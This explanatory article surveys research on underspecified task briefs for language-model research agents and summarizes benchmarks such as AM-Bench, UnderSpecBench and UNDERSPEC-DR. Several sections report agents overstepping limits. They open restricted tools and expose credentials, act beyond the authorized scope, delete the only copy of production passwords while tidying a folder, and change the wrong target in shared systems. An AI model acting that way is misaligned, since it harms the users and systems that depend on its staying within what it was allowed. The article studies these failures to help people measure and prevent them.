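# Underspecified task instructions in language-model research agents: the failures they cause and how models differ in writing them

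## What a complete research task contains

A research agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to answer a research question or run an experiment. It may search the web, read papers, write code or start training runs. It works from a brief, which is a written task from a person or another model. An underspecified brief omits something the agent needs for the intended task, or states it in a way that has several reasonable readings. The agent then has to search for the missing information, ask for it or guess. Specification quality is how well a brief lets a competent agent do the intended task without making unsupported assumptions.

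*Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives a bad and a good version of the same kind of research task. The bad version is "Research subagents and tell me what matters. Be thorough." (A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.) In the good version, the agent must search official Anthropic sources for measured costs of running teams of agents and return at most five claims, each with a web address and the exact passage that supports it. It must not survey products, and it must stop after three sources.

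In five short lines, the rewrite adds a question, a place to look, a deliverable that somebody can check, and a stopping point. "Be thorough" supplied none of these, and if anything it made the lack of a stopping point worse. The rewrite is still ambiguous, because "costs" could mean money, time or the amount of text the models process. An agent that picked the wrong meaning would return five well-sourced claims about something else.

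### Why an executor knows only its brief

In many systems, a model called the orchestrator splits a job into parts and writes a brief for each. Models called executors (subagents, in most product manuals) carry out the parts and report back. Each of these models has a harness, the software that supplies the text the model sees and runs the tools it calls. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete tasks, treats the model and the harness as a pair because the model interprets the information and the harness controls what information reaches it.

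A model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, and an executor usually starts with a fresh one. In Anthropic's agent software, the orchestrator passes an ordinary subagent only the prompt it writes for it, so the company's documentation tells developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in that prompt. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the manual page for a different harness, gives a bad and a good example of a brief under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing". The bad one is "Fix the error". The good one names the file and line, gives the error message, explains which function returns an empty value and when, and includes the project's location and Python version.

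An orchestrator can easily write the bad version because the error message is a few lines up in its own context. The meaning of "the error" is clear there, but the executor receives the phrase without those earlier lines.

The isolation is only partial. Anthropic's software also offers a fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. Nous Research's harness loads a project's standing instruction files into every subagent when the orchestrator has a workspace. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), a team of agents turned a theorem of quantum physics into a proof that a computer can check, and the orchestrator could attach notes to a brief, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. An executor can also open files, so a brief may point to a file instead of repeating its contents. But an ordinary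 executor cannot recover a decision that exists only in the orchestrator's conversation.

Designers accept this because sharing one context also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that looks up an order. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the agent's context, most of them useless for the technical problem it is solving. A separate subagent could do the lookup and return only 50 to 100 tokens. The UT Austin slides add that a separate reviewer is more independent, because it hasn't seen the builder's reasoning and has no earlier choice to defend. But each handoff loses information. According to the slides, repeated summarizing drops source links, qualifiers and open questions first, so they recommend passing the original files along.

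A good brief is self-contained and unambiguous, two properties that are easy to confuse. It is self-contained if it includes everything the executor needs or directions for finding it, and unambiguous if it has only one reasonable reading. "Rerun the evaluation with the settings we agreed on this morning" may be unambiguous, but it is useless to an executor that wasn't part of that conversation. "Compare the two attached models on the attached test set" is self-contained but ambiguous, because a competent reader could compare accuracy, speed or cost.

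### Goal, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues divide the information in a task into three kinds. Each kind can be missing from the brief or ambiguous, meaning that it allows several reasonable readings.

| Kind of information | When complete | When ambiguous | When missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The intended final state, the deliverable and the conditions for being finished | A broad aim, or several candidate outcomes | No stated outcome, deliverable or condition for being finished |
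| Context | The entities, inputs, environment and operating details that the work depends on | Cues that fit more than one entity or source | A broad goal without a key entity, source or operating detail |
| Constraints | Permitted actions, rules on access and approval, things to leave intact | A restriction whose scope or conditions are unclear | A restriction that applies but that the brief omits |

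"Context" here means the facts a task depends on, which are only part of a model's context in the technical sense.

The edits to the benchmark's tasks can be small. In one task's complete brief, the agent must count the lines in a named file and submit a single whole number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some access rules, but nothing to produce.

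The example task is to produce a sales report. The complete brief names the tool that returns the authoritative data and shows the format for submitting the result. The ambiguous version refers to "available task sources" and leaves the agent to work out which are appropriate. The version with missing context also omits the submission tool and the output files. The agent still knows it must produce a report that complies with the sales policy, but it no longer has instructions for where to start or where to put the result.

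In the constraint example, the task is to schedule a meeting. The complete brief forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, which it does not need. The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material, and the description of the profile tool presents the profile as a way to confirm the limits of the final submission. The version with a missing constraint drops the prohibition, but it also invites the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, which nudges the agent toward the forbidden tool.

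Information of any of these kinds can reach the agent through the request, the descriptions of its tools or what the tools return. Huang and colleagues classify it by its role, regardless of where it appears. A sentence in a brief may therefore look incomplete on its own but be complete once the agent reads its tool list. The kinds also overlap somewhat. "Use only the authoritative source" both identifies an input and restricts an action, and in the sales example a ban on treating archived data as authoritative remains in all three versions.

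### The four-field brief

Anthropic's advice for orchestrators covers much the same ground under different headings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's account of its research system, quotes the rule that every subagent's brief should include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries that mark where the task ends. The objective and output format give the goal, the guidance on tools and sources supplies a good part of the context, and the boundaries are constraints.

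The UT Austin slides fill in the four fields for a small investigation. The objective is to find out why a published schedule is out of date. The output is the cause, evidence by file and line, and one minimal fix. For tools, the agent may search and read files in two folders and do a dry run of the build program. Under the boundaries, the agent may not search the whole home directory or redesign the build system, and it must stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes. The slides list an instruction to edit no files under "output", although it is a constraint. This does no harm, because the executor needs the instruction and the heading matters little.

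A role name is a poor substitute for the fields. An executor can't tell from "researcher" or "reviewer" what a good result looks like or what to leave alone. Vague criteria cause the same problem. Anthropic recommends telling a subagent that checks other agents' work to run the full test suite and report all failures, rather than to "make sure it works". According to the slides, vague briefs in Anthropic's system led to duplicated searches and gaps.

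A brief could still fail with all four fields filled in, because none of them is an obvious place for information the orchestrator already has, such as the error message, the approach that failed an hour ago, or the definition the user settled on. Anthropic asks for this material separately in its documentation, and Nous Research's harness has a "context" field for it next to the "goal" field. For research work, this may well be the hardest part to write, because the orchestrator has to identify which of its information the executor lacks.

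### The two-implementer test

Lists of fields help an author remember what to include, but they do not settle when a description is complete enough, and no brief can specify everything. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research methods, offers a usable criterion. It calls a description codification-ready if a competent implementer can build a faithful first version without unsupported assumptions about the core method. A description is not ready if two competent people implementing it could make materially different choices about the method itself, with no evidence for which was intended.

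The leading example is a comparison with a "parameter-matched" dense baseline. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A dense model uses all of them on every input, while a sparse model uses only some, so a sparse model has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count. An implementer building a dense baseline to match a sparse model could match either count. The two possible baselines might differ severalfold in size, and the new method could beat one and lose to the other. This sort of defect is hard to spot because the phrase "parameter-matched" seems complete.

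Ma and colleagues define a specification defect as an omission, an ambiguity or an internal inconsistency that leaves such a choice undetermined. Their definition adds inconsistency to the missing-or-ambiguous scheme. When a description gives two incompatible values for the same setting, the executor has to choose between them, much as it would between two readings of an ambiguous instruction.

Many other choices can stay open because two implementers can make them differently and still build the same method. Ma and colleagues list random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws), hardware, file paths, conventional batch sizes, conventional settings for the training algorithm, and anything the author has deliberately left to the implementer.

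Whether a choice on the list is routine depends on the research question. A random seed is a detail in most experiments, but it is part of the design in a study of how much results vary from seed to seed. File paths are routine in a description of a method, yet Anthropic asks orchestrators in its documentation to include them. Both practices are right, because the output path seldom matters to the science, but without the input path, the executor may have no way to know which of two datasets the author meant.

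An open choice does no harm if the executor can settle it from a file, a cited paper or a firm convention in the field. The same description can therefore be ready for an agent that has the original code but not for one that lacks it. Working code is weak evidence that the executor chose correctly, since Ma and colleagues found that code can pass its tests and still implement a different method.

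Lu and colleagues similarly separated strategic from tactical decisions in their physics project. Their agents decided which existing results to use, when to abandon an approach and how to break a long argument into steps. A human supervisor decided whether the formal statement matched the theorem intended in the literature, and whether its assumptions were right. The division worked partly because a proof checker caught tactical mistakes automatically. Most experiments have no such checker, so there is less reason to expect that a bad tactical choice will be caught.

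### How guesses add up

A brief with a handful of open choices can look nearly complete. The following illustration, with invented numbers, suggests why that impression is unreliable. Suppose a brief for the baseline comparison leaves three things open: whether to match total or active parameters (2 options), which of three standard test sets to use (3 options), and whether to report the final version of each model or the one that did best on held-out data (2 options). The brief then permits

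2 × 3 × 2 = 12

different experiments. Perhaps several of them would lead to the same conclusion, but the reader of the result has no way to know that without running them.

An executor rarely picks at random, of course. Suppose instead that a brief leaves five choices open and that the executor, relying on convention and common sense, guesses each one correctly 80% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

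0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

About a third of runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) carry out the intended experiment, even though the agent has an 80% chance of guessing each of the five choices correctly. If the author specifies three of them in the brief, the share rises to 0.8² = 0.64.

The 33% figure assumes that the five choices are independent. If they aren't, and each is still correct 80% of the time, the chance that all five are correct could be anywhere from 0, if every run contains exactly one wrong guess, to 80%, if the wrong guesses always fall in the same runs. Wrong guesses probably do cluster, because a single misreading of the purpose tends to spoil several choices together. Fully correct runs would then be more common than 33%, and the runs with errors would contain more of them.

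Lu and colleagues describe such a case. Early on, their agents added an assumption that imposed two normalization conditions at once, which the general case cannot satisfy. The resulting theorem was correct but covered a much smaller class of objects than intended. By the time the human supervisor pointed out the assumption, many later steps depended on it, and removing it meant reorganizing much of the earlier argument. Counting this as one wrong guess among hundreds of right ones would badly understate the harm.

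Independence between runs is also doubtful. If a model habitually reads an ambiguous phrase one way, ten runs may repeat the same guess, and their agreement is then weak evidence of what the author meant. The repeat runs in AM-Bench don't look like independent draws at one common rate. One model that succeeded in 24.8% of runs on incomplete tasks succeeded three times out of three in 11.0% of cases, while independent draws at that rate would do so in about 1.5%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce much of that clustering even if the model had no such habit.

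### Hard tasks and ignored instructions

An agent can also fail with a good brief, through no fault of the brief's author. Huang and colleagues separate the possibilities by scoring each run on completion and compliance. A run is complete if the agent produced the required result, including any required steps along the way, and compliant if it respected the task's limits. A successful run must be both. In one task about directory permissions, a run that skipped the final validation step was compliant but incomplete. Another run did all the work but also opened a private access profile, so it was complete but non-compliant.

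The clearest way to test whether missing information caused a failure is to rerun the same agent with the complete brief, preferably several times. In AM-Bench, agents with complete briefs succeeded in 76.5% of runs and complied in 98.7%. Nearly a quarter of runs therefore failed with nothing withheld, mostly because the agent did not finish within the rules of the test, which included a five-minute limit. Only the further drop in success when information is missing can be attributed to the brief.

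A hard task and an underspecified one can look alike to an observer. Lu and colleagues first gave their agents no literature, and the agents proved a special case of the theorem by an unusual route. The agents then attempted the full theorem with only a review article and fell short. After the researchers supplied the original papers, the agents rebuilt their strategy and, with corrections from the supervisor, eventually completed the proof. Someone who saw only the attempt with the review article might have concluded that the theorem was beyond the system, when much of the trouble was missing context. A stronger agent might have managed with the review alone, so any definition of specification quality has to assume some level of competence in the reader.

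Judging whether an agent ignored an instruction requires checking the wording of the brief as well as the agent's action. In the scheduling task, an agent that opens the protected profile breaks a written rule if it was given the complete brief, but a rule it never saw if the constraint was left out. AM-Bench marks both runs as non-compliant because it scores every version against the author's original intention. That is a sensible way to measure unwanted actions, but low compliance when the constraint is missing is not evidence of disobedience.

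Completion scores need the same caution, because an agent that stops to ask for clarification and gets no answer leaves the task incomplete. If the brief did not state the goal, stopping to ask may have been the best thing the agent could do. A clarification request is an explicit question from the agent to whoever gave it the task; checking its own work or a tool's output does not count.

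## Experiments that remove information from executable tasks

To measure how much an underspecified brief hurts an agent's performance, a researcher removes or blurs one kind of information in a complete brief, runs the same agent on both versions, and scores both runs against the original task. The agent and the intended result stay the same, so a consistent drop in the score should come from the edit. Records of ordinary failures can't isolate the brief's effect in this way, because people may write their vaguest briefs for their hardest problems. The tasks have to be executable, meaning that the agent works with files and tools and a program can check what it did. An agent can score low despite good judgment, because a sensible guess still fails if the brief's author wanted something else.

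An early example, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), is an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. *LHAW* (2026) cuts passages about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from the instructions for longer tasks.

### How AM-Bench works

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two benchmarks. Of these, 28 come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses on shared tasks. Most of the tasks are office work or system administration, such as merging data files, sorting email or repairing a Python installation. A few are closer to research, including one that involves training a small add-on to a language model.

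Each task has seven versions: the complete brief, and one version each with an ambiguous or a missing goal, context or constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the weakened versions and the researchers reviewed them. They then ran five models in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), three times per version, which gives

48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs,

or 2,880 for each of the seven conditions.

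In each task, the agent has the tools it needs, distractor tools that lead to other goals or sources, and restricted tools that open protected information. In the complete version of the meeting-scheduling task, the tool descriptions include warnings that the protected profile exposes internal account information and that the validation packet exposes credentials. The version with a missing constraint omits these warnings and the ban in the request. An agent that reads the packet and then drafts a good invitation completes the task but fails on compliance.

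### What each kind of gap did

| Brief | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Average tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
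| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Unclear goals mostly kept agents from finishing the task. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs broke no rule but did not produce the required result. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness and found that 72% of its missing-goal runs never took the final action. When the goal was ambiguous, the agent seemed more likely to do something else instead. It called a tool that served some other goal in 73% of those runs, compared with 27% when the goal was missing.

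Runs with ambiguous context used about 69% more tokens than runs with the complete brief, and took ten turns on average instead of seven. In the ambiguous version of the sales-report task, for instance, no tool description identifies the authoritative data, and two of the tools provide adjacent and archived material. GLM-5.3 in Codex called such distractor tools in 75% of runs with ambiguous context, and in about 1% of runs with complete briefs. Even with the extra searching, only 28% of runs with ambiguous context succeeded.

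The median run with a missing goal used 58,400 tokens, fewer than the 74,300 of the median run with a complete brief. But of the missing-goal runs below that median, 99% did not complete the task. These runs used fewer tokens because the agent gave up early, not because it worked more efficiently.

When the constraint was missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with the complete brief, but every completed run broke a limit that the author had intended, so none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. In 49 of 60 runs of a task about creating a cloud storage bucket, agents produced the required result but broke the rules.

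This failure is probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the output can be flawless. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times, in two harnesses, from briefs that were either complete or had ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports are byte-for-byte identical, although the agent broke the access rules in five of the runs.

Missing information lowered success rates more than ambiguous information did for all three kinds of information. The difference was about 8 percentage points for context, 12 for goals and 34 for constraints.

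### Models and harnesses as readers of weak briefs

The ranking of the models depends on whether the brief is complete. The next table gives success rates averaged over the four harnesses. The last three columns cover all six weakened versions.

| Model | Complete brief (%) | Incomplete briefs (%) | Incomplete: at least one success in three runs (%) | Incomplete: three successes in three runs (%) |
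|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 24.8 | 39.9 | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 23.7 | 36.1 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.5 | 32.4 | 8.5 |

The two GPT models rank first and second with complete briefs, but fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. With complete briefs, they lead DeepSeek V4 Flash by at most two points. GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger advantage in reliability, succeeding in all three runs in 82% of cases with complete briefs, compared with 69% for V4 Flash.

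Much of the GPT models' fall comes from one harness, NanoBot, in which GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol succeeded on only 4.9% and 6.9% of incomplete tasks. Without NanoBot, Sol's average rises to about 20.4%, roughly a point below V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Luna is still last at 16.6%, and V4 Flash is still first at 25.3%. V4 Flash's lead and Luna's last place seem fairly robust, but Sol's fourth place could easily change with a different choice of harnesses.

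The GPT models did better with ambiguous constraints, where each succeeded in all three attempts in about 25% of cases, compared with 16% for V4 Flash. They fell behind when goals or context were underspecified. Running out of time does not explain this, since only 0.1% of Luna's incomplete-brief runs and 1.2% of Sol's hit the time limit unfinished, compared with 17.5% of V4 Pro's. Luna also asked for clarification less often than any other model, so stopping to ask does not explain its result. Huang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

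A harness can help one model and hurt another. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised V4 Pro's success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot was the best of all 20 pairings, at 30.6%. Individual pairings differed from what the model and harness averages would predict by about as much as the models differed from each other. Claims that a model copes well with vague instructions should therefore name the harness.

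Average success rates don't show how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in one run out of three on every task has the same average as an agent that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. With complete briefs, the systems succeeded at least once in 85% of cases and every time in 67%. With missing goals, they succeeded at least once in 24% of cases and every time in 3%. Rerunning an agent until one attempt succeeds helps only if somebody can recognize the successful attempt, which requires the information missing from the brief.

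### Objections to the design

The 0% success rate for missing constraints is largely a result of how the tasks were built. The evaluators scored agents against limits the agents had not been told about. The editors had also removed the warnings from the restricted tools, and the drafting instructions allowed a weakened brief to steer the agent toward those tools, as the scheduling brief does. A careful human contractor might well open the validation packet under those conditions. The rate therefore does not measure how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary work.

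The comparison is more informative as evidence of what stating a limit achieves. On 33 tasks that offered restricted tools in every version, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in 98 of 99 runs when the constraint was missing, 56 of 99 when it was ambiguous, and none of 99 when the brief was complete. These results still combine two effects, because the complete version includes both the ban in the request and the warnings in the tool descriptions.

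*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of prompts that are identical except that one includes a block stating what the user has authorized. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went outside the authorized scope in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. Across several agents, removing the block raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model tested. The tasks contain bait, but it is the same in both versions, so it can't account for the difference. One task asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files and the only copy of a set of production passwords, in a file named ".env.old". Three of four agents deleted the passwords.

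Despite the objection, stating limits therefore still appears to help, although the benefit may be smaller than AM-Bench suggests. Compliance in AM-Bench fell by 94 points when the constraint was missing, several times the effect in Qu and colleagues' experiment. The tasks and agents differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but AM-Bench's nudges toward the restricted tools probably explain much of the gap. In *SNARE* (2026), agents took unauthorized actions on 19.5% of harmless tasks, which is in the same range as Qu and colleagues' result, but those scenarios were also built to provoke such behavior.

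Another objection is that nobody answered the agents' questions. This matters most when the goal was missing, because agents asked questions in 32% of those runs, compared with only 5% when constraints were missing. Of all missing-goal runs, 86% ended unfinished, so more than half ended with neither a result nor a question. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would raise success on missing-goal runs from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete briefs, and that giving models this credit for asking would not change their ranking.

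Completion without a goal is also low partly by definition, because an agent whose brief names no deliverable can produce the right one only from leftover clues or by luck. The size of the drop then depends on how thoroughly the editors removed those clues. There is also no common unit for comparing the information lost by removing a goal with the information lost by removing a constraint, so the results don't show that goals matter more than context in general.

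Some edits change more than one kind of information. In the line-counting task, the versions with a weakened goal also soften a ban on certain metadata by allowing it when the deliverable clearly requires it. In the scheduling task, the versions with weakened constraints also drop the instruction to read the authoritative brief. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, drafted the variants, but its fourth-place result doesn't suggest that this gave it an advantage.

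Even so, the main comparisons hold. Each of the six weakened versions lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. Missing information is still worse than ambiguous information when runs that hit the five-minute limit are excluded. The rise in tokens with unclear context is perhaps the cleanest result, because counting tokens doesn't require knowing the hidden limits.

### Changing only the wording of the request

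Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, avoided the problem of altered tool descriptions by keeping the files, tools and scoring program fixed while varying the request. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of maintenance task for software systems, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The requests have four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about the target, and two levels of possible damage, depending on whether the system is contained or shared. Each task thus has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. A vague request may refer to the target only as "the old one" when several objects fit.

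The researchers tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses, with no human confirming each action. The figures below are percentages of the runs in which the agent took any action. A run can count in both of the last two columns.

| What changes in the request | Only the intended action | Wrong target | Beyond the intended scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from exact to vaguest | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
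| Action, from clearest to vaguest | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Possible damage, from contained to shared | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

A vague target did by far the most harm. Agents could often work out a loosely worded action if only one object fit, but when several did, they usually picked one and went ahead. Figures based only on runs with an action leave out cautious agents that took none, but the share of runs with any action fell only from 71% to 60% as the target got vaguer. As a share of all runs, correct and contained actions fell from about 48% to about 5%.

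The amount of possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The effect of describing the action vaguely is harder to interpret, because those prompts remove information but also add hints that the system is in live use.

Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is the range given in the abstract, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The rates also depend on what the task gives the agent access to. Agents went beyond the intended scope in 77% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect a whole system, but in only 14% of runs on managing work items.

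The target would count as context in AM-Bench, where compliance stayed above 90% despite gaps in context. The two findings are compatible because an agent in AM-Bench that reads the wrong sales file usually just fails to complete the report, while an agent that deletes the wrong branch does damage by that mistake alone. A missing detail about context can therefore have the same consequences as a missing constraint if the agent's first guess changes something that it can't undo.

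The maintenance tasks also suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash may lead on incomplete briefs because it guesses more readily. A model that guesses more will make more correct guesses and more harmful ones, but a ranking by success counts only the correct ones. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 had the highest rate of correct and contained actions, 36.8%, and also the highest rate of boundary violations, 46.3%. It acted in 83% of runs and asked a question in 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted about half as often, and in Claude Code it asked in 44.5% of runs. V4 Flash also had the largest share of completed but non-compliant runs in AM-Bench.

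Codex-5.1-mini's behavior also depended on the harness. It asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run.

### Briefs with a plausible but wrong explanation

A brief can also fail because it contains too much. People who report software bugs often add a theory about the cause, which may be wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from the logs of a coding agent. A user complained that a function for scoring predictions averaged over the wrong categories, and suggested that this happened whenever the list of requested categories included category 0. The function was ignoring the list. The agent accepted the user's theory and wrote a special case for category 0, which left the bug in place.

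To produce such cases systematically, the researchers started with bug reports that at least three of five models had already solved. A language model, o4-mini, read the correct fix and wrote a short, professional-sounding diagnosis that blamed something else nearby. The researchers appended this diagnosis to the report, ran an agent, and paused the run once the agent had read enough code to decide what to do. They then had a range of models take the next step from that point, and o4-mini rated each step as misled, partly resistant or resistant.

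In one misled run, the agent had already seen code that handled a certain data type correctly, but it still repeated the false claim that the type was the problem and added a redundant fix. In a resistant run on an astronomy library, the agent read the function that the diagnosis identified as the cause, found nothing there that could produce the fault, and then checked where the program first creates the data.

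Among models that completed the evaluation, the share of misled steps ranged from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The rates are also imprecise. The judge agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. The evaluation covers a single step, and an agent on the wrong track might still have recovered after running the tests. The researchers also didn't test the models at the same frozen moments without the false diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that agents sometimes follow a wrong explanation despite contrary evidence, but it doesn't measure how much the explanation added to their error rate.

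Newer models still have trouble checking a report against the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests agents on bug reports for code that is already correct. Agents struggled to recognize that they should change nothing, even when they had the project's full history and could run the code. The wording of the instructions had a strong effect. In a companion test, an incorrect patch was already in place and the code still needed a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful edit in only 29% of those cases and fixed the bug in 9%, so eagerness to edit can't fully explain the agents' failures.

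## Experiments that make research questions less specific

AM-Bench's tasks produce files and settings that a program can check. Answering a research question usually produces a long report, and two good reports on the same question can have no sentences in common. To measure how much worse reports get when the question is vaguer, an experimenter therefore needs a list of points that a good answer to the original question should cover.

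Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, made research questions less specific for deep research agents, which plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long report with citations. They call their framework UNDERSPEC-DR.

### From researchers' logs to rewritten questions

The first step was to find out what people leave out of their research questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, an open-source research agent. If an answer fell short, they revised the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied. The agent could not hold a conversation, so each revision had to stand on its own. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first.

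Wen and Dong each read the pairs and then agreed on three categories. Of the 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope (a time, place, population or field), 37% lacked precise terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria, comparisons or a format; 21% lacked more than one of these. Preferences describe the deliverable, so they are part of the goal, while scope and terms mostly identify what the question is about, which is context.

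The logs don't show how often first questions are incomplete, because every pair comes from a question that somebody revised after a disappointing answer. Some additions may also be things the researcher learned from that answer rather than forgot to mention. The sample is small, with only three people, and questions written by orchestrators may well have different gaps.

Wen and colleagues then made the same kinds of omission in existing benchmark questions. They used 500 questions from ResearchQA, three parts of ScholarQA-Bench and all of DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5.4 mini identified the kinds of information in each question, then wrote one version without each kind and one without any of them. This produced 1,922 rewritten questions. In a question about using an inhaled drug to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy, the model removed the mention of the operation. In another, it replaced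 the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus".

To check that the rewrites resembled real questions, the researchers ran the same procedure on the final questions from the logs. They paired each result with the first question the person had typed and asked GPT-4o which of the two a machine had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wen and Dong then each read half of the benchmark rewrites. They revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% because the technical term was still too easy to recognize. The GPT-4o test shows only that the rewrites look like something a person would type, not that people would leave those particular details out of those particular questions.

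### What the answers lost

Three agents answered both versions of each question, with at most 15 tool calls per question. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR are fairly small models trained for deep research, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The third agent was the general-purpose GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored how well each answer covered what the original question called for. The effect of an omission is then

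coverage of the answer to the rewritten question − coverage of the answer to the complete question.

The table gives average coverage on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | No details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
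| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

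Removing the scope significantly lowered coverage in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and so did removing precise terms. Removing preferences significantly lowered it in only four, but this count may understate their effect because only 27 of the ResearchQA questions contained any. DR Tulu's coverage fell by almost 10 points on those questions, but with so few of them the drop was not statistically significant.

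On ResearchQA, the versions in the last column seem to leave out much more than the three kinds of information combined, which is how Wen and colleagues describe them. There are 499 of these versions, but only 539 (274 + 238 + 27) with just one kind removed. If each of the 499 questions contained at least one kind, at least 459 contained exactly one, and for those, removing that kind should give nearly the same question as removing all three. Yet DR Tulu scored 29 on the versions with no details and about 60 on those without scope or precise terms, probably because the prompt for the no-details versions told the model to remove "all the important details". The last column therefore shows what happens when little more than a topic is left, and the middle columns are a better guide to ordinary omissions.

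The effect of removing a detail varied a lot between questions. DR Tulu's answer to the tonsillectomy question scored 83 when the question mentioned the operation. The score fell to 42 when it didn't, and the answer concentrated on coughing up blood and bleeding in the lungs. The answer about the fungus fell from 75 to 25 because the agent covered several kinds of fungus instead of the one species. But the answer about a drug for moderate-to-severe eczema still got full marks after the severity was removed from the question, because the agent discussed severe cases anyway. On a question about filtering biogas, the score rose from 59 to 84 when "sodium hydroxide" became "a base". These examples compare only one answer to each version, so some of the difference is probably chance.

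Wen and colleagues also suggest that agents with stronger deep-research skills are more sensitive to missing details, but the evidence for this is weak. An agent with a higher starting score has more points to lose, and GPT-5.4 lost the largest share of its starting score on two of the three benchmarks. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest with complete questions and lost the fewest points.

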